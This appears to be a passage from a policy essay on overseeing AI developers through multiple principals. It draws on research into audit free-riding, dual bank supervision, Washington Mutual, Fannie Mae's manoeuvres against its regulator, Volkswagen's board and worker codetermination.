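Better auditing tools can make free-riding worse. In the next table, an audit costs $2 million and may fail, and two audits fail independently.

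| Chance that one audit succeeds | Audits bought separately | Chance that the agencies learn the truth | Joint gain, deciding separately | Joint gain, deciding together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 75% | $11.0m | $11.0m |
| 70% | 2 | 91% | $14.2m | $14.2m |
| 75% | 1 | 75% | $13.0m | $14.8m |
| 80% | 1 | 80% | $14.0m | $15.2m |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | $16.0m | $16.0m |

A second audit matters only if it succeeds and the other one fails. When audits succeed 70 per cent of the time, the chance of this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a second audit is worth $2.1 million to the agency that buys it. If a better auditing tool raises the success rate to 75 per cent, the second audit is worth just under $1.9 million, which is less than it costs. One agency therefore stops auditing, and the chance of learning the truth falls from 91 to 75 per cent. The tool would have to succeed about 81 per cent of the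 time for the agencies together to be as well off as they were with the 70 per cent tool.

This reversal happens only when audits are fairly cheap and already succeed more than half the time. But Gailmard also proved more generally that better tools widen the range of prices at which the principals buy too few audits. In the example, that range runs from $2.5 million to $10 million when audits succeed half the time, and from $10 million to $20 million when they always succeed. The range widens because a better audit does more good for the principal who didn't pay for it, and the buyer has no reason to count that benefit.

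Making oversight a bigger part of each principal's job has the same effect, because it makes an audit more valuable to all of them. Gailmard cites suggestive evidence from the US Congress, where committees devoted to oversight had poorer networks of informants than committees that also wrote policy. A committee that writes policy can use what it learns for projects of its own.

Overseers may also have selfish reasons to look. A politician who exposes waste gets headlines that colleagues who only read the findings don't. If being the one to find the fault is worth an extra $3 million to an agency, it will buy the $12 million audit after all. It still won't buy the audit for $15 million, even though it would be well worth that to the two agencies together. Faults that are easy to explain also get more headlines, and a subtle weakness in a model's safeguards may be hard to explain.

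The principals could instead decide in advance who audits what, or let a leader decide for them. They could also make audits easier. Gailmard suggests that Congress may have been doing this in 1946, when it greatly enlarged its committees' staffs.

### Regulators who watch more because they don't coordinate

Even regulators who act separately don't always free-ride. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models a manager who can put effort into cutting costs or into *self-dealing*, such as buying supplies at inflated prices from the manager's own company. The regulators can set a target for a project's total cost. They can also monitor the firm for self-dealing and recover the money if they find evidence of it. Two monitors are more likely to find evidence than one.

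Cutting costs and self-dealing both draw on the manager's energy, so monitoring, which makes self-dealing less attractive, leaves the manager readier to cut costs. Regulators who set payments separately count this as an extra benefit of monitoring, so they monitor more than fully coordinated regulators would. But they also relax their cost targets, which leaves more room for self-dealing.

Either effect can be stronger. In the paper's leading example, two regulators who agree on monitoring but set payments separately end up with more self-dealing than a single regulator would. If they also choose their monitoring separately, they monitor so much more that self-dealing falls below the level under a single regulator. Regulators who coordinate on everything do best. If that is impossible, coordinating on monitoring alone may be worse than not coordinating at all.

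Caro Burnett and Carrasco trace part of this result to an assumption that one regulator's monitoring makes the other's more useful. They contrast it with an earlier model by Khalil and colleagues, in which one principal's monitoring replaces another's and principals who don't coordinate monitor less. The audits in Gailmard's model also replace each other, because once one succeeds the other is worthless.

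Whether overseers watch closely or leave it to each other depends partly on whether they look for the same fact or for facts that are useful together. If two agencies can run the same biological weapons test on a model, each has reason to wait for the other to do it. Suppose instead that one agency reads the test logs, the other reads what executives wrote about them, and proving that management hid a result requires both. Each agency's work is then worth more if the other does its part.

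### Bank examiners who take turns

American banks offer unusually good evidence on how two overseers treat the same firm. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). To reduce paperwork, a 1994 law encouraged state and federal examiners to take turns inspecting healthy banks, with 12 or 18 months between inspections. Each inspection ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5.

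*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the examiners between 1996 and 2010. The same bank faced both examiners on a set schedule. Without that schedule, the comparison would be misleading, because weak banks may seek out lenient supervisors.

Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners. They made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades, so a typical bank's rating repeatedly rose and fell. While a federal supervisor was in charge, banks also held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before the federal examiners were due.

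The lenient ratings probably did harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 per cent more likely to suffer severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the leniency caused the distress. They found no evidence that state examiners were corrupt or hoping for jobs at the banks. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their departments spent less on training.

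This is strong evidence about strictness and weaker evidence about safety. But only one examiner is in charge at a time, so it compares a tougher examiner with a softer one and isolates the effect of who the overseer is. It gives no support for adding overseers without regard to who they are.

The start of the rotation comes closer to testing whether the number of overseers matters. Before it, federal and state supervisors both oversaw each state-chartered bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks over the eight quarters before and after the change with similar national banks and savings institutions, whose supervision hadn't changed. Once the examiners took turns, the state-chartered banks got better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans, which the researchers interpreted as signs of more lenient supervision.

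Supervision loosened when one examiner was made clearly responsible for each inspection, which suggests that the main problem with joint inspections was not that each examiner left the work to the other. However, the change also meant that banks saw the tougher federal examiner half as often, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that this examiner had prevailed in the joint period. Supervision may have loosened because inspections lost a second examiner or just because the federal examiner came less often.

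Supervision can also weaken while the number of supervisors stays the same, since a distant supervisor may be much less effective than a nearby one. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied the effects of a US bank regulator closing some of its field offices. Banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby, which raised their risk of failure.

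### The second regulator at Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed on 25 September 2008. It was the largest bank failure in American history. The bank had two federal overseers. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), its main regulator, carried out the full inspections. The FDIC insured its deposits, so it stood to lose a great deal if the bank failed. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the failure would have used up the whole insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase hadn't agreed to take over the bank's assets.

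In Gailmard's terms, the FDIC had an excellent private reason to look, and it tried. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) reports that an agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to ask the OTS for permission to examine information at the bank. To get permission, the FDIC had to show that the bank was very risky, which it couldn't do without the information. The FDIC asked for access every year from 2005 to 2008, and the OTS resisted each time. The OTS argued that the FDIC could rely on the OTS's own work.

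*Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2010) reached a similar view, blaming feeble oversight, weak standards and infighting between agencies for what the bank had been able to do. In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, Levin (2010), the subcommittee's chairman, compared the OTS to a guard dog that kept the FDIC away. In February 2007, for instance, the FDIC asked to check whether the bank's loan files followed new federal guidance on risky mortgages. The OTS refused, although it had no plans to check them itself.

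The OTS detected more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, which summarises the subcommittee's final report of 2011. Yet the OTS kept rating the bank satisfactory until 2008, relied largely on the bank's own system to track whether it had fixed the problems, and never took formal enforcement action.

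The OTS's ratings also weakened the FDIC's power to charge risky banks more for insurance, because FDIC rules based the price largely on the main regulator's ratings. The bank's premium therefore didn't reflect the growing risk that FDIC staff had noted in their reports. In 2008 the FDIC challenged the rating, and the OTS conceded seven days before the bank failed.

The FDIC was partly to blame. It could take enforcement action itself when the main regulator wouldn't, but it didn't do so in 2008 because the procedure was so cumbersome. In 2007 it also passed up a chance to raise the bank's premium slightly.

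This single case can't show what either regulator would have done alone. The OTS might have been just as lenient, while the FDIC might have acted sooner. But the case does show that a second overseer can add very little. The FDIC needed the OTS's permission to examine the bank and the OTS's rating to charge it more. An AI regulator that had to rely on another agency's tests, and get that agency's consent before running its own, would be in much the same position.

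### What overlapping regulators cost

The bank evidence covers one industry. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured overlap across American listed companies. They took the full text of the *Federal Register*, the daily publication in which US agencies announce rules, proposals and hearings, and used software to sort it into 100 topics. For each topic they worked out every agency's share of the words and calculated

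fragmentation = 1 − (the sum of the squared shares)

A topic that belongs to one agency scores 0, one split 75 to 25 between two agencies scores 0.375, and one spread evenly over many agencies scores close to 1. The researchers then used companies' annual reports to estimate how much each topic mattered to each company in each year from 1995 to 2019.

When a company's topics became more fragmented, its overheads rose the following year, while its productivity, profits and growth fell. The effects were modest. A rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation reduced the return on assets by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. The same rise was associated with fewer newcomers, including 0.67 fewer stock market listings among a company's close competitors. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) add in the published version that small firms became more likely to leave their industry.

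Agencies can impose these costs by duplicating each other's demands or by contradicting them. To separate the two, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at companies whose main topics were usually covered by joint agency publications. Agencies are unlikely to contradict each other in a document they write together. The effect on overheads was about a fifth smaller for those companies, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency does more damage than duplication. If one compliance document can satisfy two AI laws, a developer avoids much of that damage.

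Of the studies here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of how widely oversight is spread. It compares a company with itself over time and with others in its industry, and it controls for the total amount of regulation. But it measures costs to companies and leaves out any benefit to the public, so we can't tell from its figures whether a company spends more because two agencies catch more violations or because it fills in the same form twice.

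One result counts in favour of dividing regulators. Companies facing more fragmented regulation spent less on lobbying, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about where to direct it. This is consistent with Laffont and Martimort's argument that a divided regulator is harder to bribe, but lobbying isn't bribery, and less lobbying doesn't prove that the regulators were tougher.

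Shared ownership can also raise costs. In a 2007 study, the political scientist Rune Sørensen compared Norwegian refuse companies owned by one municipality with those owned by several, and found that costs were higher where ownership was more dispersed. Free-riding would explain this, because a council that owns a tenth of a company gets only a tenth of any savings from reviewing the accounts carefully.

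The councils in Sørensen's study act through a company they own together, so they form a collective principal, unlike the bank regulators. The study directly compares different numbers of owners, and it measures cost, which is reasonable for refuse collection. But councils choose whether to join such companies, and those that join may differ in other ways from those that don't.

### Inspectors from other power stations

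American nuclear power is the best-known case in which a second overseer seems to have helped. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed and inspected reactors when one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year the industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees told its story in his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*.

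Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the companies, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. The institute sent teams to every plant, including experienced staff from other companies, and graded what they found. Chief executives learned in front of their peers how their plants compared with everyone else's. Federal inspectors mostly checked whether a plant followed the rules, while the institute's teams focused more on whether people ran it well.

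The institute couldn't close a plant, and shaming the owners didn't always work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it pressed the owners for years to improve, with little success. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the company's board, and senior executives left. The regulator had the power to close the plant but lacked the institute's detailed knowledge of how badly it was run.

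Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s, which is evidence about safety and not only about cost or strictness. But it's unclear how much of the drop came from adding the institute as a second overseer, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident and stationed more inspectors at the plants, and operators gained experience.

The institute added a different kind of inspection to that of a single strong regulator, rather than splitting one job among many agencies. "Nuclear materials" is among the least fragmented of the 100 topics that Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured, with a clear federal jurisdiction. Aviation safety inspection is also among the least fragmented, and that didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

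### When a second overseer adds something

The institute's nuclear inspectors and the FDIC both had a strong stake in preventing a disaster, so motive doesn't explain why one did better than the other. Access explains much more, because the institute's teams could walk around a plant and form their own opinion, while the FDIC had to argue with another agency before it could open a loan file. Enforcement also mattered. The institute couldn't shut a plant, but it worked beside a regulator that would. The FDIC had no such help from the regulator it worked with, and its own powers were too awkward to use in time.

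It also helps if one overseer's work doesn't make the other's unnecessary. The two sets of nuclear inspectors were looking for different things, so they had less reason to wait for each other. Bank examiners who take turns don't have to wait for each other either, but a lenient inspection can undo a strict one, and a year or more may pass before the tougher examiner inspects a bank in trouble.

A second public body overseeing an AI developer would probably add most if it had its own right to test models and investigated something the first body didn't. For example, one might test models for dangerous abilities while the other investigated whether staff could report problems and whether management acted on them. If both had to cover the same danger, they would need to agree beforehand who runs which test, and neither should be able to stop the other from investigating.

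AI developers would find it harder to copy the nuclear industry's own inspectorate. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their reactors without risking the loss of customers. AI developers compete directly, and the people best able to judge a rival's safety work could also make the most use of its secrets. Like the nuclear companies, AI developers fear that an accident at one company will bring regulation on all of them, but they may have to pay independent inspectors rather than inspect each other.

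## Can managers play their principals against each other?

Washington Mutual's two regulators fought over who could look at the bank's loan files. Managers who answer to several principals could deliberately start such fights or exploit existing ones.

Managers can play their principals against each other in four main ways. Suppose an AI developer answers to investors, a safety regulator and a body of trustees. Its managers could tell each a different story, for example by telling investors that the safety tests are a formality and the regulator that they are exhaustive. This works until someone compares the accounts. If it isn't clear who is in charge, managers could also take each question to the principal most likely to give the answer they want. They could use one principal's aims to resist another's demands, telling the regulator that publishing test results would harm investors, and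 telling investors that safety work caused a missed profit target. And if the principals can dismiss the chief executive only by agreeing, managers could prevent a dismissal by winning over some of them.

In the models of bonuses and audits, managers only respond to what their principals do. Here managers cause some of the trouble themselves, so it matters how much they can get away with.

### How much room disagreement gives managers

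*Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott, 1996) studies this question for American government agencies, which answer to the president, the House and the Senate. According to *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process* (Kim, 2005), Hammond and Knott argue that an agency can safely adopt any policy its principals can't agree to replace.

Suppose three principals each want a different level of caution from an AI developer. On a scale from 0 (release everything at once) to 10 (release almost nothing), they prefer 2, 5 and 9, and each likes a level less the further it is from their own. Management chooses a level, which the principals can then replace if the rules allow.

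| Who can change management's choice | Levels that stand | What a manager who wants 3 gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three principals, if they agree | 2 to 9 | 3 |
| Any two of the three | 5 | 5 |
| Any one of them, but only to demand more caution | 9 or more | 9 |

If all three must consent and management picks 3, the principal at 2 will block any increase and the other two will block any decrease, so 3 stands. The same is true of every level from 2 to 9. Only a choice outside that range can be overturned. If management picked 1, all three would want more caution, and the principal at 2 would accept any increase to a level below 3, so a manager who would like 1 does better to choose 2.

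Under majority voting, the only stable level of caution is 5. The principals at 5 and 9 would vote to raise a level of 3, and the principals at 2 and 5 would vote to lower a level of 7. Separate vetoes therefore give managers more freedom than a voting board does. If each principal has a veto, a new chief executive could cut the level from 7 to 2, and the principal at 2 could stop the other two from restoring it.

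Management's room to choose depends on how far apart the principals are, not directly on how many there are. When everyone must consent, adding a fourth principal who wanted 7 would change nothing, but adding one who wanted 10 would widen the range to between 2 and 10. If the original three had wanted 4, 5 and 6, management could have chosen only between 4 and 6.

In Hammond and Knott's argument, as with the UN weapons inspectors, a principal can use its veto to stop the others from overruling management. A veto over releases instead forces management to satisfy the strictest principal, as in the last row of the table. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry about a developer whose investors could block a regulator's orders, but not about one whose regulator and trustees can each halt a release.

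A voting board isn't completely safe either, because an outcome of 5 is stable only if the directors disagree along a single scale. Suppose three directors must divide a $90 million testing budget among biology, hacking and fraud, and each cares about only one of these. An equal split loses to a proposal that gives biology and hacking $45 million each. That proposal loses to one that gives hacking $60 million and fraud $30 million. This can continue indefinitely, because two directors can always gain at the third's expense. The final budget therefore depends on which proposal is voted on last, which management can often influence because it writes the agenda.

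Principals who expect to disagree later can also tie management's hands beforehand. Kim describes work by the political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran, who expect Congress to write more detailed laws, and so leave agencies less discretion, when it is in conflict with the president. (Two others, Huber and Shipan, expect such conflict to leave agencies more discretion.)

The evidence from government mostly supports Hammond and Knott. Kim studied how American officials enforced workplace safety rules and found that the overall level of enforcement mainly followed shifts in what politicians wanted, while officials' discretion depended on how much the political institutions disagreed.

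Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, surveyed federal executives about who influenced their agencies' policies, and 2,225 people from 128 agencies answered at least some of the questions. Congress had less influence relative to the White House where more congressional committees were involved. Because the survey compares Congress with the White House, this result doesn't show that the agencies' managers gained the influence Congress lost. The president, who can act without consulting a committee, may have gained it instead. An AI developer with a dozen quarrelling public overseers might likewise listen mainly to its largest investor.

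### Telling it apart from weak oversight

A scandal at a company with several principals doesn't prove that managers played them against each other, because the principals may just not have been paying attention. Evidence would be much better if it showed managers asking one principal to restrain another, or giving the principals contradictory accounts to tell each what it wanted to hear.

Even then, managers might have tried the tactic and failed. To show that it worked, a researcher would need to find a principal who was about to act, but who gave up or lost the power to act because managers had brought in another principal. Comparing the company with similar ones that had fewer principals would also help.

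### Fannie Mae and its regulators

Fannie Mae, which finances American home loans, was a shareholder-owned company with a public mission set by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). A separate regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), supervised the company's financial soundness. OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) describes how, from 1998 to mid-2004, managers manipulated the accounts to hit profit targets. They overstated income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion. The same managers also worked hard to weaken OFHEO.

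Fannie Mae's influence over its regulator went back to the law that created OFHEO in 1992. The law limited the new agency's powers and made it ask Congress for its budget every year, which OFHEO calls a key political victory for Fannie Mae's management. Fannie Mae's lobbyists then worked to keep that budget small. A January 2000 memo to the chief executive, Franklin Raines, listed keeping OFHEO in the annual budget process among the things to ask for. According to OFHEO, management wanted the agency to depend so heavily on Fannie Mae for information and expertise that the company would in effect regulate itself.

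When OFHEO proposed rules anyway, managers and their lawyers looked for a friendlier authority. In 2001 they opposed a rule on how much capital Fannie Mae had to hold, and an outside lawyer asked whether the housing secretary might "come to our aid". The lawyer thought a dispute between HUD and OFHEO could go to the Justice Department. In January 2003 Daniel Mudd, the chief operating officer, wrote that a Treasury official had agreed to talk to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices companies' financial reporting, about what to do if OFHEO was "not falling in line". In 2004 OFHEO proposed a rule that would have barred Raines from being both chairman and chief executive. Fannie Mae's staff discussed whether they could argue that such rules were the SEC's business. According to one e-mail, the SEC might prefer to approach OFHEO orally rather than in writing.

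Fannie Mae's managers went further after OFHEO opened a special examination of the company in 2003. In April 2004 Congress asked HUD's inspector general to investigate how OFHEO was conducting that examination, and especially whether it had leaked confidential information. OFHEO later found a draft of the request on Fannie Mae's computers that was nearly identical to the final letter and almost two weeks older. Duane Duncan, who ran the company's lobbying, admitted under oath that Fannie Mae had generated the request. He also testified that the company's top people expected the inspector general's report to discredit OFHEO's findings.

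Fannie Mae then campaigned for the release of that report, although it was legally restricted. The report appeared on a congressional website for one hour, long enough for the company to obtain it and pass it on to directors, analysts and congressional staff. Around the same time, the lobbyists tried to get Congress to withhold $10 million from OFHEO until the agency had a new director. Congress replaced that clause with a non-binding call for the director's dismissal.

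Fannie Mae's managers also used its public mission to argue for special rules. They promoted the idea that whatever was good for the company was good for housing and the nation. An AI developer could easily make the same argument about national security.

They also controlled what their own board heard. In June 2003 Mudd told the head of human resources that the chairman's office should review any information sent to directors, and that the corporate secretary's staff should be present at conversations with them. (Mudd later said this applied only to that executive.) In August the general counsel told the board's audit committee that a thorough review had found no merit in a whistleblower's complaints about the accounts. A day earlier, the general counsel had written to the chief financial officer that issues were still open.

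OFHEO was describing attacks on itself, so it had a motive to make them look sinister. But it relied on the managers' own e-mails and on sworn testimony, and more direct evidence of managers playing their principals against each other is unlikely to exist. Some of this conduct was ordinary legal argument, since a company with two regulators may fairly ask which of them has final authority over accounting. Drafting a congressional complaint against a regulator during its investigation, or tying the regulator's budget to the removal of its director, is much harder to defend.

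The tactics don't seem to have worked very well once the examination was under way. Fannie Mae's managers had chosen to register its shares with the SEC in 2002, which could improve the company's image. This added a principal, which they later asked for help against OFHEO. In December 2004 the SEC agreed with OFHEO that some of the accounting was wrong and ordered Fannie Mae to correct it. Raines left, and the company agreed to a $400 million penalty in a settlement with both regulators (OFHEO 2006). Keeping OFHEO short of money in the years before may have protected managers better than the later quarrels did, though nobody can say how much sooner a better-funded agency would have found the manipulation.

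Having several regulators also doesn't explain why managers manipulated the accounts. The simpler reason given in OFHEO's *Fannie Mae Façade* (2006) is that their bonuses depended on earnings. More than $52 million of the $90 million that Raines received from 1998 to 2003 depended directly on earnings-per-share targets. For 1998, managers needed $3.23 a share to earn their maximum bonuses, but a fall in interest rates had added $440 million in costs. They recorded only $240 million of it, brought forward a tax credit adjustment planned for 1999, and took the rest from a reserve.

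Enron's managers also falsified its accounts, though the company had an ordinary board and far fewer public overseers. OFHEO's *2006 Performance and Accountability Report* (2006) describes similar problems at Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's counterpart. But Freddie Mac also answered to OFHEO, so comparing it with Fannie Mae can't show what difference the division of regulators made.

Fannie Mae's board was also a single collective principal. OFHEO judged its members knowledgeable and well qualified, yet they let management control their agenda, papers and minutes, so managers could get around them without a rival principal. The division among public authorities probably mattered more after the manipulation had begun, because managers could seek help from several authorities against an investigation.

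### Volkswagen's alliance for growth

At Volkswagen, the different interests were represented on one board. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors a separate management board. Volkswagen's had 20 members. The workforce chose ten, the Porsche and Piëch families controlled five seats, and the state of Lower Saxony appointed two. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016), the families had 50.7 per cent of the shareholders' votes. Lower Saxony had 20 per cent, enough to block major decisions.

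From 2007 to 2015, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by equipping at least 11 million vehicles with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. On the road, the vehicles could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In *The Bug At Volkswagen*, Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015) regard misconduct throughout the company as the primary cause of the emissions scandal, but they blame the make-up of the board for the culture behind it. In their post for CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that worker directors have to oversee a workforce that includes themselves. Shareholders' representatives on such boards often respond by settling business informally with management, holding fewer meetings and sending out papers late, which leaves the board less able to monitor anyone. They add that Lower Saxony's politicians wanted jobs for their voters.

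Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired Volkswagen's board after nine years as chief executive, wanted to build the world's biggest carmaker. His family held its stake through a company in which other investors owned half the shares. So, by a rough calculation, the family bore only about 16 per cent of any fall in Volkswagen's value, despite having most of the votes. Growth suited Piëch, the workers and the state, so none of them had much reason to question how management achieved it.

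If this is right, Volkswagen's managers pleased most of their principals at once, which is almost the opposite of playing them against each other. Elson and colleagues also blame conflicting objectives among board members, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint that the objectives were too closely aligned. The alignment explanation is more convincing. It means that adding a principal doesn't add scrutiny if the new principal wants the same thing from management as the others. For example, worker directors with valuable shares in an AI developer might be as keen on a fast release as the investors are.

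The best candidate for a manager playing principals against each other at Volkswagen is an episode from April 2015, before the fraud became public. Piëch announced that he was dissatisfied with the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, and tried to remove him, but the board's inner committee did not follow Piëch (Hartwich, 2015, *Germany's corporate governance problem*). The premier of Lower Saxony, the head of the works council and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche all backed Winterkorn, and Piëch had to resign. The worker directors and the state's two representatives together had 12 of the 20 votes, so they could keep a chief executive in office even if every other director wanted a change.

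Neither account of this apparent break in the coalition describes Winterkorn persuading anyone to desert Piëch. The workers and the state may have preferred Winterkorn, in which case the majority got what it wanted. Piëch's complaint was also about the company's performance, not its emissions, so replacing Winterkorn probably wouldn't have changed the software.

Elson and colleagues more plausibly claim that, in the longer run, a chief executive could survive only by keeping the workers and the state content. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI suggests that staff may protect a chief executive who has earned their support, even if they have no board seats.

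Volkswagen's managers did use the emissions software to mislead one principal, the regulators, by making cars run cleaner in laboratory tests than on the road. But they could have done the same if the company had had a single owner.

### Carmakers with other kinds of board

Companies without worker directors have faced similar accusations. In 2023 the American engine maker Cummins agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay a $1.675 billion penalty to settle US claims that it had fitted hundreds of thousands of pickup truck engines with software to defeat emissions tests. Among German carmakers with worker directors, Daimler agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion over US claims about its diesels, while BMW faced no comparable US penalty. So this kind of scandal can happen without worker directors, and having them doesn't always lead to one. Three companies are too few to show whether worker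 directors make such scandals more or less likely. That would take studies of codetermination's average effects.

The timing also counts against blaming worker directors or the state alone, because both had been on Volkswagen's board for decades before the cheating began in 2007. Something else must have changed, such as the company's plans for growth or the difficulty of meeting emissions limits.

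Other commentators put less weight on worker representation. *Did the German Stakeholder Model Fail in Wirecard and Volkswagen*, from ECGI, a European network of corporate governance researchers, finds that the German model in general had little to do with the scandal. It blames aggressive expansion, a hierarchical culture and a tight circle of family and state shareholders. openDemocracy's *Volkswagen's insider system isn't necessarily bad system* partly defends the company's governance but accepts that labour was powerful enough for observers to call the arrangement "co-management". INSEAD Knowledge's *VW What Happened and What Happens Next* sees virtues in codetermination but argues that Volkswagen's board put the interests of shareholders and employees ahead of the company's long-term needs.

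Elson and colleagues could reply that they blame the whole combination of a dominant family, a state shareholder and worker directors. That is fair, but it makes their claim almost impossible to test, because hardly any other carmaker has the same combination.

American regulators, who were principals without seats on Volkswagen's board, ended the fraud. They could refuse to approve the company's new cars, and they threatened to after independent road tests contradicted its results. They didn't need information or permission from the families, the workers or Lower Saxony.

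### Comparing notes

Principals can guard against contradictory stories by telling each other what management has told them. An AI developer's regulator could read what the company tells investors about its testing schedule, and the company's trustees could read what it tells the regulator. Laffont and Martimort's work suggests that sharing findings too early can make agencies easier to capture, so each agency could first file a report that it can't later withdraw, and the agencies could then compare reports.

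Fannie Mae's history is another reason to protect an overseer's budget. It also suggests that the law should specify which authority decides each question, so that managers can't choose the one most likely to give the answer they want. A developer that asks one authority to intervene with another should have to do so in writing. OFHEO could document the campaign against it in such detail largely because it had the right to examine Fannie Mae's internal records, including e-mails that the managers probably never expected a regulator to read.

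## What have worker and public seats on boards changed?

Volkswagen is only one company. To estimate the average effect of worker directors, economists compare many companies that are as similar as possible except that only some have worker directors. They can do this because several European governments have introduced or withdrawn *codetermination*, the legal right of workers to elect some of a company's directors, at a particular date or company size.

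### Companies founded on either side of a date

Until August 1994, almost every German stock corporation, however small, had to let its workers elect a third of the supervisory board. A new law then exempted stock corporations founded after that date with up to 500 employees, but permanently kept the requirement for those that already existed.

In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2019), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies that started within two years of the change. They checked that founders hadn't timed their paperwork to get the rules they preferred. They also compared these companies with limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same.

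Worker seats on boards had little effect on pay. Estimates of the increase range from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent, depending on the method, and the simplest comparisons rule out anything above 4 per cent. Workers didn't get a larger share of what the company produced either.

The companies with worker directors had roughly 55 to 80 per cent more fixed assets per worker, though with a very wide margin of error. Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that worker directors would deplete a company's assets by steering money to the workforce, and that investors would respond by withholding capital. Output per worker was, if anything, slightly higher at the companies with worker directors. Profits were not measurably different, although the data left out dividends.

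Perhaps workers who expect to stay for decades want their company to invest for the long run. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining also mention the possibility that worker directors help managers expand the company at the owners' expense. At an AI developer, a longer-term focus would probably favour safety, but this kind of expansion might well mean training bigger models sooner.

### A voice in Finland and a false lead in Norway

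In 1991, Finnish workers gained a legal right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees. The law left the details to each firm and its staff. If they couldn't agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on a governing body chosen by the firm. Most firms put the representatives on the management team, where fewer than 2 per cent of them could vote.

Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms that had just over and just under 150 employees before the law. Output per worker rose about 7 per cent more in the larger firms. The share of workers who lost their jobs involuntarily each year fell by about 2 percentage points, or a seventh. Finland was then in a deep recession, so the effect on layoffs may not carry over to better years.

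The gains most plausibly came from shared information. Representatives told the researchers that they carried news in both directions, and some managers sought them out because they felt cut off from the staff. This is encouraging for AI, where the people who run the tests often know things the board doesn't. It suggests that a worker representative can be useful without the power to overrule anyone.

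In Norway, a simple comparison of firms with and without worker directors can easily mislead. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, used records of 1.6 million workers and 128,000 firms from 2004 to 2014. Workers who moved from a firm without worker directors to a firm with them got 4 per cent more pay than colleagues who moved to another firm without them. Their pay was also safer, since a 10 per cent fall in a firm's value added reduced wages by 0.9 per cent at firms without worker directors but only 0.2 per cent at firms with them.

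Norwegian firms with worker directors pay more because they are larger and more unionised. The pay advantage disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues took account of those differences. Workers gain the right to a board seat when their firm reaches 30 employees, and the share of firms with worker directors jumps at that size, but pay doesn't. Pay also stayed much the same after firms gained their first worker director.

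Anyone who compares AI developers will face the same problem. A developer that voluntarily gives its staff a board seat probably listened to them already, so a good safety record afterwards wouldn't show that the seat helped.

### Harmless or powerless?

The small average effects suggest that worker directors don't ruin companies, as some feared. But the effects may be small only because the directors have no power, in which case they couldn't stop dangerous releases.

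There is quite a lot of evidence that worker directors don't have much influence. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer review the European studies in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2021) and point out that workers typically hold a minority of seats, so shareholders' directors can always overrule them by voting together. In large German companies workers elect half the board, but the chair, who usually represents the shareholders, can break a tie. Some German companies reduce workers' influence further by moving decisions into committees that shareholders control. In Finland, Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 worker representatives, and fewer than 5 per cent thought they could affect strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One representative they interviewed said that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided".

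The effect of a minority of worker directors depends heavily on whether the other directors vote independently. Suppose a board has nine directors, three elected by workers and six by shareholders, and a release needs five votes. If the shareholders' directors always vote alike, the workers' directors never change the outcome. But suppose each shareholders' director independently favours a release with probability 0.8, and the workers' directors all oppose it. Then at least five of the six shareholders' directors must vote yes, which happens 66 per cent of the time. If shareholders had chosen all nine directors, the release would have gone ahead 98 per cent of the time.

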